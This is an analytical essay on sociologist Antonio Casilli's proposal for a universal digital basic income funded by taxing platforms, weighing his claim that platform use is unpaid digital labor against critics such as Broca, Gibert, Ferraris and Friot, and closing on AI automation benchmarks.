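# Antonio Casilli's proposal of a digital basic income funded by platforms

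## The proposal and the claim that using a platform is work

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at the engineering school Télécom Paris, proposes a digital basic income, a regular cash payment to every person with no means test and no duty to work. Governments would finance it by taxing digital platforms such as Google, Facebook and Uber. Basic income is an old idea that supporters defend on many grounds. Casilli argues that people who use platforms are working for them, mostly unpaid and often without knowing it, and that the income would repay them collectively. His proposal therefore depends on a claim about what counts as work, and many of the objections to it start with that claim.

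Casilli trained as an economist at Bocconi University in Milan, where the successors of operaismo, an Italian Marxist current focused on labour, were influential. He left Italy in 2001 and began studying the social aspects of the internet in France, where he wrote about trolls, fake accounts and Wikipedia vandals. He says he returned to the subject of labour around 2012, when he began to wonder whether disruptive users were resisting something that had started to feel like a job.

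Casilli was defending a basic income by 22 August 2014, when he and Benjamin Tincq spoke about it at the first summer university on basic income, in Périgueux. *Digital Labor* (Casilli, 2015), his half of a short book with the sociologist Dominique Cardon, mentions the idea as compensation for users but does not develop it. He presented the full version in a lecture on 9 September 2016 at Cerisy, a conference centre in Normandy. *La plateformisation comme mise au travail des usagers* (Casilli, 2018), the printed text of that lecture, ends with the elements of a "revenu universel numérique".

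In December 2017, Casilli told Roberto Ciccarelli in *Antonio Casilli*, an interview for the Italian newspaper il manifesto, that a tax on what Google earns from its Italian users could fund a basic income. He returned to the idea in the conclusion of his book *En attendant les robots* (2019). Il manifesto interviewed him at least twice in 2020. In the April interview, which Resoli (2020) forwarded to a mailing list as *Antonio Casilli*, he talked about platforms appropriating value during the pandemic. In September, after the book came out in Italian, he told Ciccarelli that a "reddito sociale digitale" (digital social income) would take wealth back from the platforms and return it to the workers who had produced it. *Waiting for Robots* (2025), the English edition, calls it "universal digital income".

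### Digital labor and the value it yields

Casilli uses the English term "digital labor", even when he writes in French, for paid or unpaid activity that platforms break into small tasks and turn into data from which they draw value. He likes the word "digital" because it comes from the Latin for finger, and so much of this activity is clicking. In the 2015 book, he says an online activity resembles work in three ways: it produces value that the platform's owners keep, a contract (the terms of use) governs it, and metrics such as follower counts and ratings measure it. He thinks every post and photo meets all three conditions, as does merely logging in.

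*Cannibal Machine*, Martin Gibert's 2020 review for La Vie des idées, sets out the three kinds of digital labor covered in the 2019 book. The familiar kind is on-demand services, such as Uber driving and food delivery. Casilli argues that much of a driver's job is also done with the fingers. In the 2018 chapter he maintains that drivers spend more time planning their week in the app, managing their ratings and setting up their profiles than they spend driving. Passengers do some of this work too, he says, when they manage the reviews drivers give them and supply location data.

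Micro-work consists of very small online tasks, such as labelling an image, that pay a few cents each. The best-known marketplace for it is Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Gibert cites the book's figures of a hundred million such workers worldwide and 260,000 in France. The French figure is doubtful. In *Le hacker et le tâcheron*, the sociologist Sébastien Broca (2020) points to a rebuttal by three researchers who consider an estimate of 250,000 exaggerated.

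The remaining kind is social media use, which nobody commissions and almost nobody gets paid for. People disagree about whether scrolling through Facebook is work, though hardly anyone disputes that couriers and people who label images for Amazon's clients are working. The case for paying everybody depends on whether scrolling counts as work, because a large part of the population does it.

Casilli distinguishes three kinds of value that platforms get from their users' activity. First, users sort information when they fill in a profile, like a video or swipe on a dating app. Gibert repeats an estimate that Facebook's users produce 4.3 billion likes a day. Second, platforms earn revenue from data, mainly by selling targeted advertising, which brought Facebook $55 billion in 2018. Third, the data train AI systems, which need many human examples. A single action can create all three kinds of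 value. For example, tagging a friend in a photo helps to file the photo, shows advertisers who knows whom, and gives a face-recognition system a labelled face.

### reCAPTCHA

Casilli repeatedly uses the example of reCAPTCHA, Google's version of the test that asks website visitors to prove they are human by typing distorted words. The federal magistrate judge Jacqueline Scott Corley (2016) described how the two-word version worked in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*. Google already knew the first word and used it for the security check. The second was a word from a scanned page that Google's text-recognition software had failed to read. Google showed it to several people until their answers agreed, then corrected its transcription. According to the complaint, Google provided some of these transcriptions to paying customers such as the New York Times and used others to improve Google Books and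 Google Maps, where it sells advertising.

The user types two words and passes the test, and Google gets a word transcribed that it would otherwise have had to pay someone to read. Later versions asked people to read house numbers or match pictures, which helped Google's image-recognition systems. Casilli calls this the same digital labor that people are paid for on Mechanical Turk, done for free. The comparison is strong because transcribing scanned text is an ordinary job on micro-work sites. Casilli notes in the 2018 chapter that the system's inventor, Luis von Ahn, and his colleagues described its users as a "workforce" when they presented it in 2008, which partly supports his view. The paid and unpaid groups also overlap, since Gibert reports that paid micro-workers have to pass a CAPTCHA-type test every forty-five minutes to show that they are not machines.

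Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who lived in Massachusetts, typed two such words in August 2014 to open a Gmail account. In January 2015 she sued Google on behalf of everyone in her position, alleging that it extracted free labour by hiding what the second word was for. Her claims were for deceptive and unfair business practices and for unjust enrichment. Casilli is therefore not quite right to present the suit, in a footnote to the 2018 chapter, as an attempt to win employee status for users, though her lawyers did argue that California has a policy of paying people for the work they perform. The footnote also omits that Judge Corley dismissed the case on 3 February 2016, seven months before the Cerisy lecture, and refused leave to amend the complaint.

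The judge's reasons bear directly on Casilli's claim. She found that Rojas-Lozano had lost nothing, since "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage". No reasonable consumer would expect pay for the few seconds it takes to type a word, and American courts disregard such small amounts of time even between employers and employees. No one had shown her a law that entitles non-employees to payment for transcribing a word. Users also received a free email account and better maps in return. Rojas-Lozano's lawyer admitted that he had never asked his client whether she would have refused to type the word had she known.

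*Les deux critiques du capitalisme numérique* (Broca, 2015) describes an earlier suit in which unpaid Huffington Post bloggers claimed $105 million of the $315 million that AOL paid for the site in 2011. A New York court rejected their claim in 2012 because they had always known they would not be paid. Rojas-Lozano, by contrast, lost partly because nothing suggested that knowing would have stopped her, so the two rulings together leave individual users few grounds to sue.

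These suits weaken Casilli's argument less than they may seem to, because both concerned what a platform owes to particular people, and Corley weighed one person's few seconds. Casilli is interested in the total value of everyone's activity. He valued a click in India in 2019 at $0.008. At that price, Facebook's likes would be worth roughly $34 million a day. The figure is crude, because nobody could sell that many clicks without the price collapsing, but it shows how amounts too small to matter to a court can add up to one that matters to a company. This may be why he wants a collective payment.

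### Is it work?

Cardon was the sceptic in the 2015 book. He described the change in the debate by saying that the internet used to be nice and no longer is, a remark quoted in *Du travail à façon de la multitude au coopérativisme* (Beraud, 2017). In the 2000s, scholars such as Yochai Benkler had described online participation as sharing and cooperation, and its participants as amateurs and enthusiasts. If users are doing roughly what they did then, a sceptic can fairly ask whether their activity is now considered labour only because researchers' attitudes have changed.

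Casilli does not deny that users are generous, but he argues that generosity no longer settles whether they are working, now that companies have built their revenue on it. He also rejects the idea that an enjoyable activity cannot be work. Plenty of paid jobs are sociable or creative, and unpaid labour has long existed in the form of housework and volunteering. Social media is also not always fun. The 2019 book cites field studies in which young people from working-class backgrounds describe the drudgery of using Facebook to keep an eye on what others reveal about themselves.

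Gibert finds Casilli's argument about "click farms" the most decisive. These farms pay people to like and share posts, and fake clicks on Facebook reportedly brought in $200 million in 2013. Casilli argues that if a paid click is work, the same click by an unpaid user is also work.

Click farms are not conclusive evidence that using a platform is work. Businesses buy fake likes because they pass for real ones, and a real like is worth something to an advertiser because nobody ordered it. It carries information about what a person wants, which a fake like only imitates. Click farms do show that an ordinary like has a market value, which is enough for anyone who defines work as whatever produces value for a company.

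Broca rejects that definition. He argued in 2015 that making value creation the only test of work is questionable even within Marxist theory, and that many of the people concerned see what they do as leisure. He quotes Tiziana Terranova, whose 2000 essay on "free labor" started much of this debate, as later conceding that calling participation work was more a political choice than an empirical description. In *Le digital labour, extension infinie ou fin du travail ?* (2017), Broca discusses the tendency to treat more and more social activities as labour and warns of an "infinite extension" of exploited work. Marc-Antoine Pencolé suggests in the journal Krisis that digital labour may at first have been an umbrella term for loosely connected phenomena.

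Casilli's own writing gives these critics some support. He wrote in 2015 that the reasoning behind digital labor, taken to its limit, makes simply being online the model case, because a connected phone produces data whether or not its owner touches it. But a concept of work that includes carrying a phone in one's pocket no longer identifies anything a person does.

Broca suggests instead that people work when they control neither the conditions of their activity nor what becomes of its product. He expects this test to reduce the number of online activities that count as work. It probably would, though perhaps by less than he thinks. Using reCAPTCHA clearly counts, because users must type a word to proceed and have no say in what Google does with it. Facebook users choose when and what to post but control little after that. According to Casilli, the share of people who saw a given post fell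 from 12% to 6.2% between October 2013 and February 2014 because Facebook restricted its reach, while offering wider reach to those who paid.

In the 2018 chapter, Casilli argues that platforms give users orders through notifications. Employment law looks for subordination, meaning that one party gives orders and the other carries them out, and a person idling on social media seems to take orders from nobody. Casilli argues that notifications such as "Click here", "log in" and "rate this product" are orders to perform a task, disguised as leisure. He wants the terms of use to recognise, in some cases, a "technical parasubordination", a term he adapts from the Italian legal category for people who are formally self-employed but depend on a client who coordinates their work. He cites the sociologist Christian Licoppe, who considers notifications central to changes in contemporary capitalism,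 and the philosopher Maurizio Ferraris, who sees a disciplinary force in them.

This is partly right, since notifications do get people to pick up their phones when they hadn't intended to. But ignoring an order normally has a consequence. A courier who ignores the app loses income, while a Facebook user who ignores a notification is just sent another. Casilli's account describes on-demand work well and reCAPTCHA adequately. For ordinary social media use, it shows only that platforms exert pressure, as advertising also does, and that isn't enough to establish subordination.

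Gibert, who admires the book, also objects that Casilli seems to overlook what users receive. Facebook gives them free information, entertainment and attention, and Gibert thinks this is still a good deal even though they give up their data. Corley made a similar argument about the free Gmail account. This is a serious objection to calling the work "unpaid", but a farmhand who gets board and lodging is still working, and the open question is whether the board and lodging are fair pay. Gibert also asks what happens to the theory if AI systems come to learn from unlabelled data, or from data about the weather or animals. Large language models already do most of their early learning from unlabelled text, but people wrote most of that text, so the question about labels has lost some of its force. However, the human contribution can now be writing someone did years earlier for other reasons, which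 is harder to describe as a task.

### What falls if the claim falls

If the critics are right that using a platform is not work, the proposal no longer explains why the money is owed. Casilli says the income would end the theft of wages from users, but without work there is no wage to steal. The proposal also loses the continuity he sees between people who label images for cents and people who scroll. Couriers and micro-workers would still have claims against the platforms for contracts, minimum rates and union rights, but these would not extend to the rest of the population.

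The tax could be justified even if using a platform is not work, because a government can tax what a company earns from data about residents without deciding whether those residents were working. The argument that data are a commons could also hold, since a community can own something that none of its members worked to make. Paying everyone, including people who never go online, needs some other justification even if Casilli is right about work, because those people have done no digital labor.

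## Why Casilli rejects payment for each click

Casilli opposes paying each user for what they do on a platform, although this is the obvious remedy if using a platform is work. Several writers have proposed such payments, and a few companies have tried them. Casilli's reasons for opposing them lead to his other main argument for a digital basic income, which is that data are a commons.

### Wages, royalties and vouchers

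In the 2015 book, Casilli discusses two proposals. He attributes the more left-wing one to the scholar Andrew Ross, who in 2012 raised the possibility of paying users a real wage. The other comes from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), Lanier proposed that platforms pay people micro-royalties, very small sums owed each time a platform used their data or content, even for a click, much as a manufacturer pays a patent holder. Lanier thought civil liberties had failed to protect personal data, so only commercial law could give people control over it. The French think tank GenerationLibre (2018) makes a similar argument. It wants people to legally own their data, and it expects a data market to shift power from platforms to users by giving everyone some capital.

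The companies' schemes were more modest. In the 2018 chapter, Casilli lists the Spanish telecoms firm Telefónica, which offered to compensate subscribers for their data, and Microsoft, which offered vouchers for films and music to British users of its search engine, Bing. TSU, an experimental social network, paid users a commission whenever it made money from their profiles.

Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three co-authors developed the idea of individual payment further in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff et al., 2018). The paper contrasts two attitudes. Under "data as capital", firms collect data as a by-product of consumption and keep the returns. Under "data as labor", people own their data, and platforms pay them according to its marginal value, which is how much adding it improves a system's predictions. The paper also argues that free data holds back productivity,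 because companies get unpaid labels from web users through reCAPTCHA, or buy them from micro-workers who know little about the subject, when they could pay people with the expertise.

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues associate basic income with the "data as capital" view, in which it supports people whom AI puts out of work. They prefer to create "data jobs". Casilli agrees with them that producing data is labour, but he sees this as a reason for a basic income.

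### The case against a price per click

Casilli's first objection is that people would have to own their personal data to sell them. In *Quatre thèses sur la surveillance numérique de masse*, Casilli (2014) calls this private ownership the "privatisation de la privacy". He thinks it would create a "marché répugnant" (repugnant market), a term for trade that people consider wrong in itself, such as the sale of organs or bets on terrorist attacks. In the 2015 book he asks whether anyone has the right to sell an arm or an eye.

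The comparison with organs is weak because someone who sells their location history still has it, unlike someone who sells a kidney. The comparison also fits badly with Casilli's own claim that data come from labour, since most adults make a living by selling their labour. And it does not apply to Ross's wage, which would pay people for an activity without making them owners of the data. There is still the worry that people who sell their own data often sell information about their friends as well.

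His argument about bargaining is better. He expects platforms to impose one-sided terms on isolated users and to push pay down as users compete. In 2014, he cited a warning from the Conseil national du numérique, a French advisory body, that individual sales would bring in only "revenus anecdotiques" (trivial sums) and would deepen inequality. At the $0.008 a click that Casilli quoted for India, a person who liked ten posts a day would earn about $29 a year. This is also a problem for his own proposal, because sharing the same money equally does not raise the average payment.

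Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues give evidence that users have little bargaining power. They cite an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which researchers varied pay at random and measured the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage change in work offered when pay changes by one per cent. It was well below one. In the textbook model, a single buyer of labour facing an elasticity *e* pays workers a fraction *e*/(1+*e*) of what their extra work is worth to it. That fraction is half when the elasticity is one, and a third when it is 0.5. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues estimated even lower elasticities among active members of a Microsoft scheme that rewards Bing searches with loyalty points.

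They conclude that users need a "data labor union". The union would control platforms' access to its members' data, so it could call a strike. On a social network, members' friends would press them not to break the strike. Gardels reports in *Data As Labor* that Weyl and Matt Prewitt now argue that people who create value through shared data should organise as industrial workers did.

Casilli can hardly object to collective bargaining, since he has argued since at least 2014 that users, companies and states negotiate privacy collectively. He has also followed users' attempts to act together, such as the 2014 suit in which 25,000 people asked Facebook for €500 each. His point about bargaining therefore counts against Lanier's original scheme and the company vouchers, but not against a union that negotiates for millions of people.

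Casilli also objects to payment by the click even if the rates are well negotiated. In the 2018 chapter, he cites Broca's warning about the endless extension of exploited work to argue against it. If money replaced people's social reasons for going online, he argues, every kind of digital labor would drift towards micro-work. A wage would also bring discipline and competition between workers. He also thinks the preoccupation with pay distracts from workers' other needs, including insurance, training, control over their hours and the right to organise.

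The Bing estimates give some reason to doubt that paying for each click would push users towards micro-work. If active members hardly searched more when Microsoft offered them more points, the points did little to turn searching into a job. But loyalty points are a small incentive in a rich country. Casilli's fear is more plausible where a few cents matter, and he notes that the people who do the most micro-tasks live in the Philippines, Pakistan, India, China and Bangladesh.

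### Data as a commons

Casilli's alternative starts from the way people produce data. He does not set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The data that platforms use come from social relations, such as friendships, conversations and sharing within groups.
2. They are therefore the joint product of a collectivity, and no individual or company should own them privately.
3. Platforms extract value from this joint product.
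4. Payment for that value should therefore go back to the collectivity.

As Casilli put it in 2015, payment should try to give back to the commons what was extracted from the commons.

The premise that personal data are collective has good support. Casilli and Tubaro (2018), in *Notre vie privée, un concept négociable*, argue that nothing is more collective than a personal datum, since friends' profiles and shops' databases contain information about each of us. They also ask who has rights over the information that a relationship generates, particularly when a platform's recommendation brought the two people together. Casilli's 2014 essay gives the theory behind this argument. The American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defined privacy in 1890 as the right to be let alone, which suggests a core of secrets that outsiders must not penetrate. On social media, Casilli says, people instead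 reveal a little, see how their contacts react and work out with them what should stay private. The French foundation Digital New Deal makes an economic version of the argument, that one person's data have little value until someone links them to other people's.

A photograph shows why this makes individual payment difficult. Suppose Ana photographs Ben, Chloé and David, posts the picture and tags all three. The platform can use the tags to learn who spends time with whom. Say it earns one cent from each of the three pairs among Ben, Chloé and David, or three cents in all. If the platform paid each person what it would lose without them, it would owe Ben two cents, because two of the pairs include him, and the same to Chloé and David. It would owe Ana all three cents, because without her there would be no photograph. These payments would total nine cents, three times what the photograph earned.

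Economists do have ways of dividing such sums. One, the Shapley value, averages the value each person adds across every order in which the four could have joined. It gives Ana one cent and the others two-thirds of a cent each. But somebody has to choose that rule over the alternatives, work out what the picture would have earned with each person missing, and repeat this for billions of pictures. The platform also has nowhere to send David's share if he has no account. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues, whose scheme depends on measuring marginal value, admit that many conceptual and computational problems remain.

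So individual shares are hard to assign, and any rule for assigning them is open to dispute. But that does not make the photograph public property. Film crews and law firms often divide joint earnings among named people. The group behind Ana's picture is four friends, and they have no obvious reason to share their three cents with the rest of France.

Casilli's argument depends on the larger claim that the value comes from pooling everybody's pictures. This is plausible for training AI, where one more photograph makes almost no difference but a billion make a great deal. But then the people who create the value are the platform's users all over the world, not the population of any one country. If France taxed Facebook and paid the money to French residents, users in Kenya would get nothing for their contribution. Casilli does say that the income should be transnational and take account of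 differences in the cost of living, but no existing government could pay such an income on its own.

### From a commons to a cash payment

People who share a commons, such as a village pasture or a fishery, usually decide together who may use it and how. But the digital basic income would be a cash payment, so it would give recipients no more influence over what Facebook records about them or whom it sells advertising to.

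This gap matters because Casilli has asked for control as well as money. In 2014 he wanted citizens to confront companies and states collectively over the terms of use, and called for infrastructure that would make communities of users more autonomous. His frequent co-author Paola Tubaro (2018), in *La vie privée, un bien commun ?*, likewise argues that privacy must be negotiated collectively and that the negotiation must connect users' rights with data labour.

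The 2025 English edition of his book partly closes the gap. According to Lamoureux's (2025) review in La nouvelle revue du travail, *Antonio A. Casilli, Waiting for Robots*, Casilli concludes by calling for digital labor to carry the same rights as ordinary employment, including unemployment insurance and union representation. He also supports platform cooperatives, which their workers or users own and run, because the movement behind them wants to socialise data, treating it as a collective good for users and workers to share fairly.

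Cooperatives and a basic income are compatible. In Novara Media's *How Platform Cooperativism Can Unleash The Network* (2017), an advocate of cooperatives also welcomes a future in which everyone has a basic income. A drivers' cooperative could let its members decide what happens to their trip data, which a cash payment would not do. But it would not affect the data Facebook already holds, or pay people outside the cooperative. According to Lamoureux, Casilli also considers national unions and associations insufficient when companies can send the work abroad. He therefore also wants laws on global supply chains, and he praises the one the European Parliament passed in April 2024.

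Cash payments could even make it harder for people to gain control over their data. A platform that pays for data can claim to have bought them, which is close to Casilli's complaint about Lanier. Casilli could fairly reply that a tax is not a purchase, just as a factory does not gain a right to pollute by paying corporation tax. However, a government that relied on data collection to fund everyone's income would lose money whenever it restricted that collection. Casilli has particular reason to worry about this, because he warned in 2014 that states buy citizens' data for surveillance.

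### Ferraris's Webfare

Even if the money should go back to the collectivity, it need not go back as cash. The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris (2021) starts from much the same premises as Casilli but reaches a different conclusion in *Dal Welfare al Webfare*, his response in the newspaper La Stampa to an interview Casilli had given it the month before. Ferraris agrees that people produce value for platforms whenever they are online, and calls the platforms factories that do not pay their workers. He too wants to tax them and redistribute the proceeds, in a system he calls "Webfare", a welfare state for the age of the web.

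He would spend the money on education and retraining for people who lose their jobs. He rejects both a "distribuzione a pioggia" (scattering money over everyone) and a "reddito di cittadinanza" (citizens' income). The second phrase was also the name of a means-tested benefit that Italy had introduced in 2019, so he may have meant that benefit. Either way, his objection to scattering money over everyone applies to Casilli's proposal.

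Ferraris also sees a use for the individual payments that Casilli opposes. If users demanded money for their activity, he argues, platforms would have to give up some of their profits, however little. Like the receipts a bar gives its customers, the payments would record how much value is produced in the European Union, and governments could then tax that value. He is far less worried than Casilli about privacy, and doubts that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa has any real interest in our affairs.

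Webfare is a problem for the commons argument because it returns value to the collectivity, as the argument concludes we should, without paying anyone a basic income. Casilli can answer that Webfare is a poor way to repay people for their work, since someone who had used Facebook for fifteen years and kept their job would receive nothing. But that answer relies on the claim that using Facebook is work, so the commons argument cannot justify a cash income by itself.

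## Who would be paid, and what the income would change

Casilli sets out the terms of the digital basic income in one sentence near the end of the 2018 chapter. Everyone would receive it, across national borders and on top of existing benefits, and a tax on platforms would finance it. Some of these terms are hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument.

### The terms of the payment

Casilli uses "unconditional" to mean that every citizen would get the money regardless of how they use digital services, how well connected they are and how good they are with computers. The word usually means that there is no means test and no duty to work. Casilli also rejected a duty to work in an interview with Ciccarelli (2020), where he complained that Italy's Five Star Movement had turned the idea of an income into "workfare", meaning benefits that people must work or look for work to receive.

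A person without a phone would get as much as someone who posts all day. In *How digital platforms use underpaid microworkers*, an interview for Polytechnique Insights, Casilli says that 93% of French people use Google, so in practice paying everyone is not very different from paying every user. Paying only users would give people a reason to open accounts they did not want, and some authority would have to check who had one.

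The income should also be transnational and take account of the cost of living in each country. If prices in France were three times those in the Philippines, an income of €30 a month in Paris would be €10 in Manila, and both recipients could buy the same things. That seems fair as a way to support people, but less obviously fair as repayment for work, since the person in Manila may have spent the month labelling images for French companies while the person in Paris scrolled through Facebook.

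Casilli's remarks about funding point towards national payments instead. He says Google should pay French tax in proportion to the data French citizens produce. If each government keeps what it raises from its own residents' data, each country would have its own basic income, and the amounts would differ greatly. A transnational income would need governments to pool the money, or an international body to collect and distribute it, and he proposes neither in the chapter.

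Casilli insists that the income could not and should not replace pensions, benefits or other social rights that people have won. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a long-standing defender of basic income, is more flexible. In Ballast's *Revenu de base ou salaire à vie ?* (2021), an interview first printed in 2016, he describes an unconditional floor under everyone's income and expects governments to restructure and resize other benefits around it. Casilli's rule protects people who would lose from such changes, like a disabled person whose current benefits are worth more than the new payment. But it also means that governments could not save on those benefits to help fund the income.

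Casilli doesn't say in the chapter how much the income would be, who would distribute it, or whether children would receive it. The version the French politician Benoît Hamon defends would pay €750 a month, while Van Parijs thinks even €300 or €400 would matter to someone who wanted to leave a job.

The status of non-citizens is also unclear. "Tout citoyen" (every citizen), taken literally, excludes a migrant who delivers meals in Paris, even though they produce data for the platform just as the French customer does. Excluding them would be odd for a payment meant to recognise work, so Casilli may have used the word loosely. Publishers Weekly's 2024 review of *Waiting for Robots*, the English edition of his book, describes the money as going "to the public", which is no more precise.

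### Would click workers be able to refuse bad work?

Casilli expects the income to free click workers from depending on what he calls "micro-salaires de la faim" (starvation micro-wages). His research group, DiPLab, studied French micro-workers in 2019 and estimated that there were 260,000 of them, a figure that is contested. According to Casilli, they earned €21 a month on average. About 56% were women, 43.5% had at least two years of higher education, and nearly half of those surveyed said they did the work because they needed the money.

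An income of €21 a month would match what the average French micro-worker earns from micro-work. Paying that sum to 260,000 people would cost about €66 million a year. Paying it to everyone in France, the great majority of whom are not micro-workers, would cost roughly €17 billion a year.

A basic income that only matched people's earnings from micro-work would not necessarily end their dependence on it, because many need far more than they earn this way. Casilli told Berthier (2019), in *Numérique : vers un travail en micromiettes ?*, that French micro-workers are often below the poverty line, and that some are employees whose wages do not last the month. Someone who is €200 short each month before earning €21 from micro-work would still be €158 short after receiving another €21, and would probably keep micro-working.

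In *Could universal basic income counter the gig economy's problems?*, Lehdonvirta (2017), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks a basic income would let gig workers negotiate on more equal terms, provided it were high enough. Governments usually respond to bad gig work by trying to make it more like a standard job, with guaranteed hours and notice periods. A basic income would not change the contract, but it would give workers something to live on if they turned down the work.

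A trial in rural Kenya gives this some support. The charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day for twelve years. Other villages got the same daily payment for two years or a single lump sum, and a hundred got nothing. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported the early results in *Universal Basic Income* (2023). People did not work less overall, but they moved from wage work to self-employment. So at least some people leave employers when they have another source of money, even a small one by European standards.

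Online work differs from wage work in a Kenyan village because the client can easily hire someone in another country. If French workers with a basic income refused to label images for two cents each, the client could hire workers in Madagascar or Tunisia, where Casilli says many French-speaking micro-workers live. The income would therefore improve French workers' bargaining position much more if people in those countries received it too. The first effect Casilli expects thus depends on the transnational condition, which is the hardest one to meet.

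Lehdonvirta also doubts that money is enough. His research with colleagues in Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa suggests that the people who benefit from online work typically already have a good education, good health and other resources. With a basic income, someone without these resources could afford to refuse a bad gig but might not find a better one. He therefore suggests talking about "universal basic resources", such as education, alongside basic income. The French micro-workers are better educated than average, so this concern applies less to them.

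### Is it still pay?

Casilli also expects the income to bring recognition, by making users' work visible and showing that it belongs in the same category as paid micro-work. But a payment that ignores what each person contributed is hard to call remuneration. Someone who labels ten thousand images would receive the same income as someone who makes a single search, though the labeler would also keep any fees from the micro-work site.

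In the chapter, Casilli calls the income a way of remunerating digital labor, but when he discussed redistribution to platform workers with Ciccarelli in 2017, he said it "wouldn't be a wage". The two statements are compatible if he means that society is paid as a whole and divides the money equally.

The Italian economist Andrea Fumagalli gives a reason for dividing it that way. According to Il manifesto global, he thinks labour still produces value, but companies can no longer measure how much each person's labour adds when production relies on "the commons". In his view, basic income is therefore neither a salary for labour nor a reward for merit.

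This works fairly well for social media, where one person's contribution is hard to separate from everyone else's, but badly for micro-work, where the platform counts and pays for every task. Even when people's shares can't be measured, it doesn't follow that the shares are equal or that everyone has one. Equal division is a reasonable rule when nobody can agree on a better one, but it is a political choice and needs to be defended as one.

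Van Parijs does not treat basic income as pay. He argues that most of what anyone earns comes from a collective inheritance that nobody alive deserves, and that society should share it more evenly. This argument also covers people who never go online. Casilli could borrow it, but it applies to the profits of banks and carmakers as much as to Google's, so it gives no reason to tax platforms in particular.

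A flat payment may also do little to make work visible. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil money, but this doesn't lead people to think that the residents produce the oil. People notice hidden work more readily when it stops or when someone else starts doing it. Casilli told Ciccarelli that during the pandemic Facebook had to admit that false news had spread because moderators in Spain and Ireland were not working. Lamoureux describes a newer example from the English edition. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company cut its staff from 7,500 to 1,000 and left users to check facts, a job that employees had done. A payment linked publicly to such cases would make Casilli's point better than an anonymous payment to everyone.

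### The objection that it subsidises bad jobs

Some of the strongest criticism of basic income in France comes from the left. The economist and sociologist Bernard Friot and his allies in the group Réseau salariat call basic income capitalism's "roue de secours" (spare wheel). As Ballast summarises their view, it gives people enough to survive on but leaves companies in private hands and employers as powerful as before. Tendance Claire, a far-left current, adds that basic income makes the labour market more flexible. Critics worry that Uber could pay drivers less if the state covered part of their living costs, much as landlords can raise rents when tenants receive housing benefit.

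Friot proposes a wage for life instead. Ballast's *Bernard Friot : « Je pratique à la fois christianisme et communisme »* (2019) describes a monthly wage that every citizen would receive from adulthood until death, paid from social contributions and graded by qualification. The wage would recognise everyone as a producer of economic value. That is close to Casilli's claim about users, but Friot draws the more radical conclusion that the job market should be abolished.

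Van Parijs answers the subsidy objection by arguing that basic income pushes some wages down and others up. People keep it when they work, so they can accept lower pay for a job they like or learn from. They also keep it if they refuse work, which lets them demand more for a job that is unpleasant and teaches them little. He quotes Joseph Charlier, who proposed a guaranteed income in 1848 and predicted that chimney sweeps would quit unless their earnings rose by at least three quarters.

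A basic income could raise or lower the pay for micro-work. The work is repetitive and teaches people little, so its pay should rise if the income lets them refuse it. But people can do it at home in spare moments, and some might accept even less for it if they no longer had to live on what it pays. A small income would make lower pay more likely, because it would supplement people's earnings without being enough to let anyone refuse the work.

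Federico Chicchi, a sociologist at the University of Bologna, takes the criticism further than Van Parijs does but still supports basic income. In *Reddito di base tra crisi del lavoro salariato*, Chicchi (2025) argues that Van Parijs underestimates its use in conflict. He wants workers to use it as leverage against employers, because people with another income are harder to blackmail with the threat of losing their jobs. Like a permanent strike fund, a basic income of €400 a month could let couriers stay off the app longer than they could with nothing, though this too depends on the amount, which Casilli has not given.

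Collectif des associations citoyennes (2017), a French network of associations, published the further objection that a generous basic income needs a heavy levy on profits, so people who hope it will free them from capitalism come to depend on capitalism's growth. This is a particular problem for Casilli because he also supports platform cooperatives. If these replaced Uber or Facebook, the profits meant to fund the basic income would shrink, and he would need another source of money.

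### Lost jobs and hidden work

The usual argument for basic income today is that machines will take people's jobs. La Vie des idées (2017) describes supporters who cited forecasts that automation would soon destroy about 10% of French jobs, and pessimistic forecasts that it would destroy up to four times as many within 10 to 25 years. Astrid's *Le revenu universel de Thomas Paine à Sam Altman* notes that the heads of AI companies now predict a jobs "apocalypse" as if it proved how good their products were, while promoting universal income as the antidote. Elon Musk has backed universal income for a decade.

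Casilli wants an income because people are still working and platforms are hiding that work, not because he expects robots to replace them. He told Ciccarelli that the replacement of people by robots is a lie employers have used to threaten workers since the nineteenth century. In the 2018 chapter he traces the prediction back to the English economist Thomas Mortimer in 1801, and notes that several researchers dispute the 2013 Oxford study behind the claim that 47% of jobs could disappear. *Waiting for robots* (Casilli, 2021) cites studies in which new technology creates more low-tech jobs than high-tech ones.

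Casilli's proposal therefore avoids an objection to the argument that a basic income is needed because robots will take jobs. LCR-La Gauche's *Le monde merveilleux du revenu universel* points out that if robots do part of our work, everyone could work shorter hours, as happened after many earlier gains in productivity. Shorter hours would still leave Facebook users unpaid for what they do on the site.

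But Casilli's view of what AI can do is outdated. In 2019 he told Berthier that commercial AI meant weak systems such as Siri and Alexa, which were useless without human help. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

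The index makes the job-loss argument considerably stronger than it was when Casilli dismissed it. It does not measure how many people will lose their livelihoods, because a freelance project is not a whole job and cheaper work can increase demand. Much of the work at risk is the kind people already find through platforms.

The index is less informative about hidden work, because it scores what an agent delivers and not how many people helped to train it. According to Lamoureux, Casilli argues in the English edition that generative AI still needs micro-workers to train it, check its output and sometimes imitate it. In one case, people watch security footage for shoplifters while the customer believes that software is doing it. Such jobs can exist alongside very capable models. Lehdonvirta had already written in 2017 that splitting a job into small tasks for gig workers can be the first step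 towards automating it, and that gig workers then train and supervise the algorithm.

If AI needs fewer of these workers in future, Casilli's case will depend more and more on work people did in the past. A basic income would then suit them better than a wage, because it would continue after the tasks stopped, like a pension for having helped to build the systems. But the freedom to refuse a bad gig would be worth much less, since a client who can give the job to an AI system has little reason to offer better terms.

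### Employee status and supply chains

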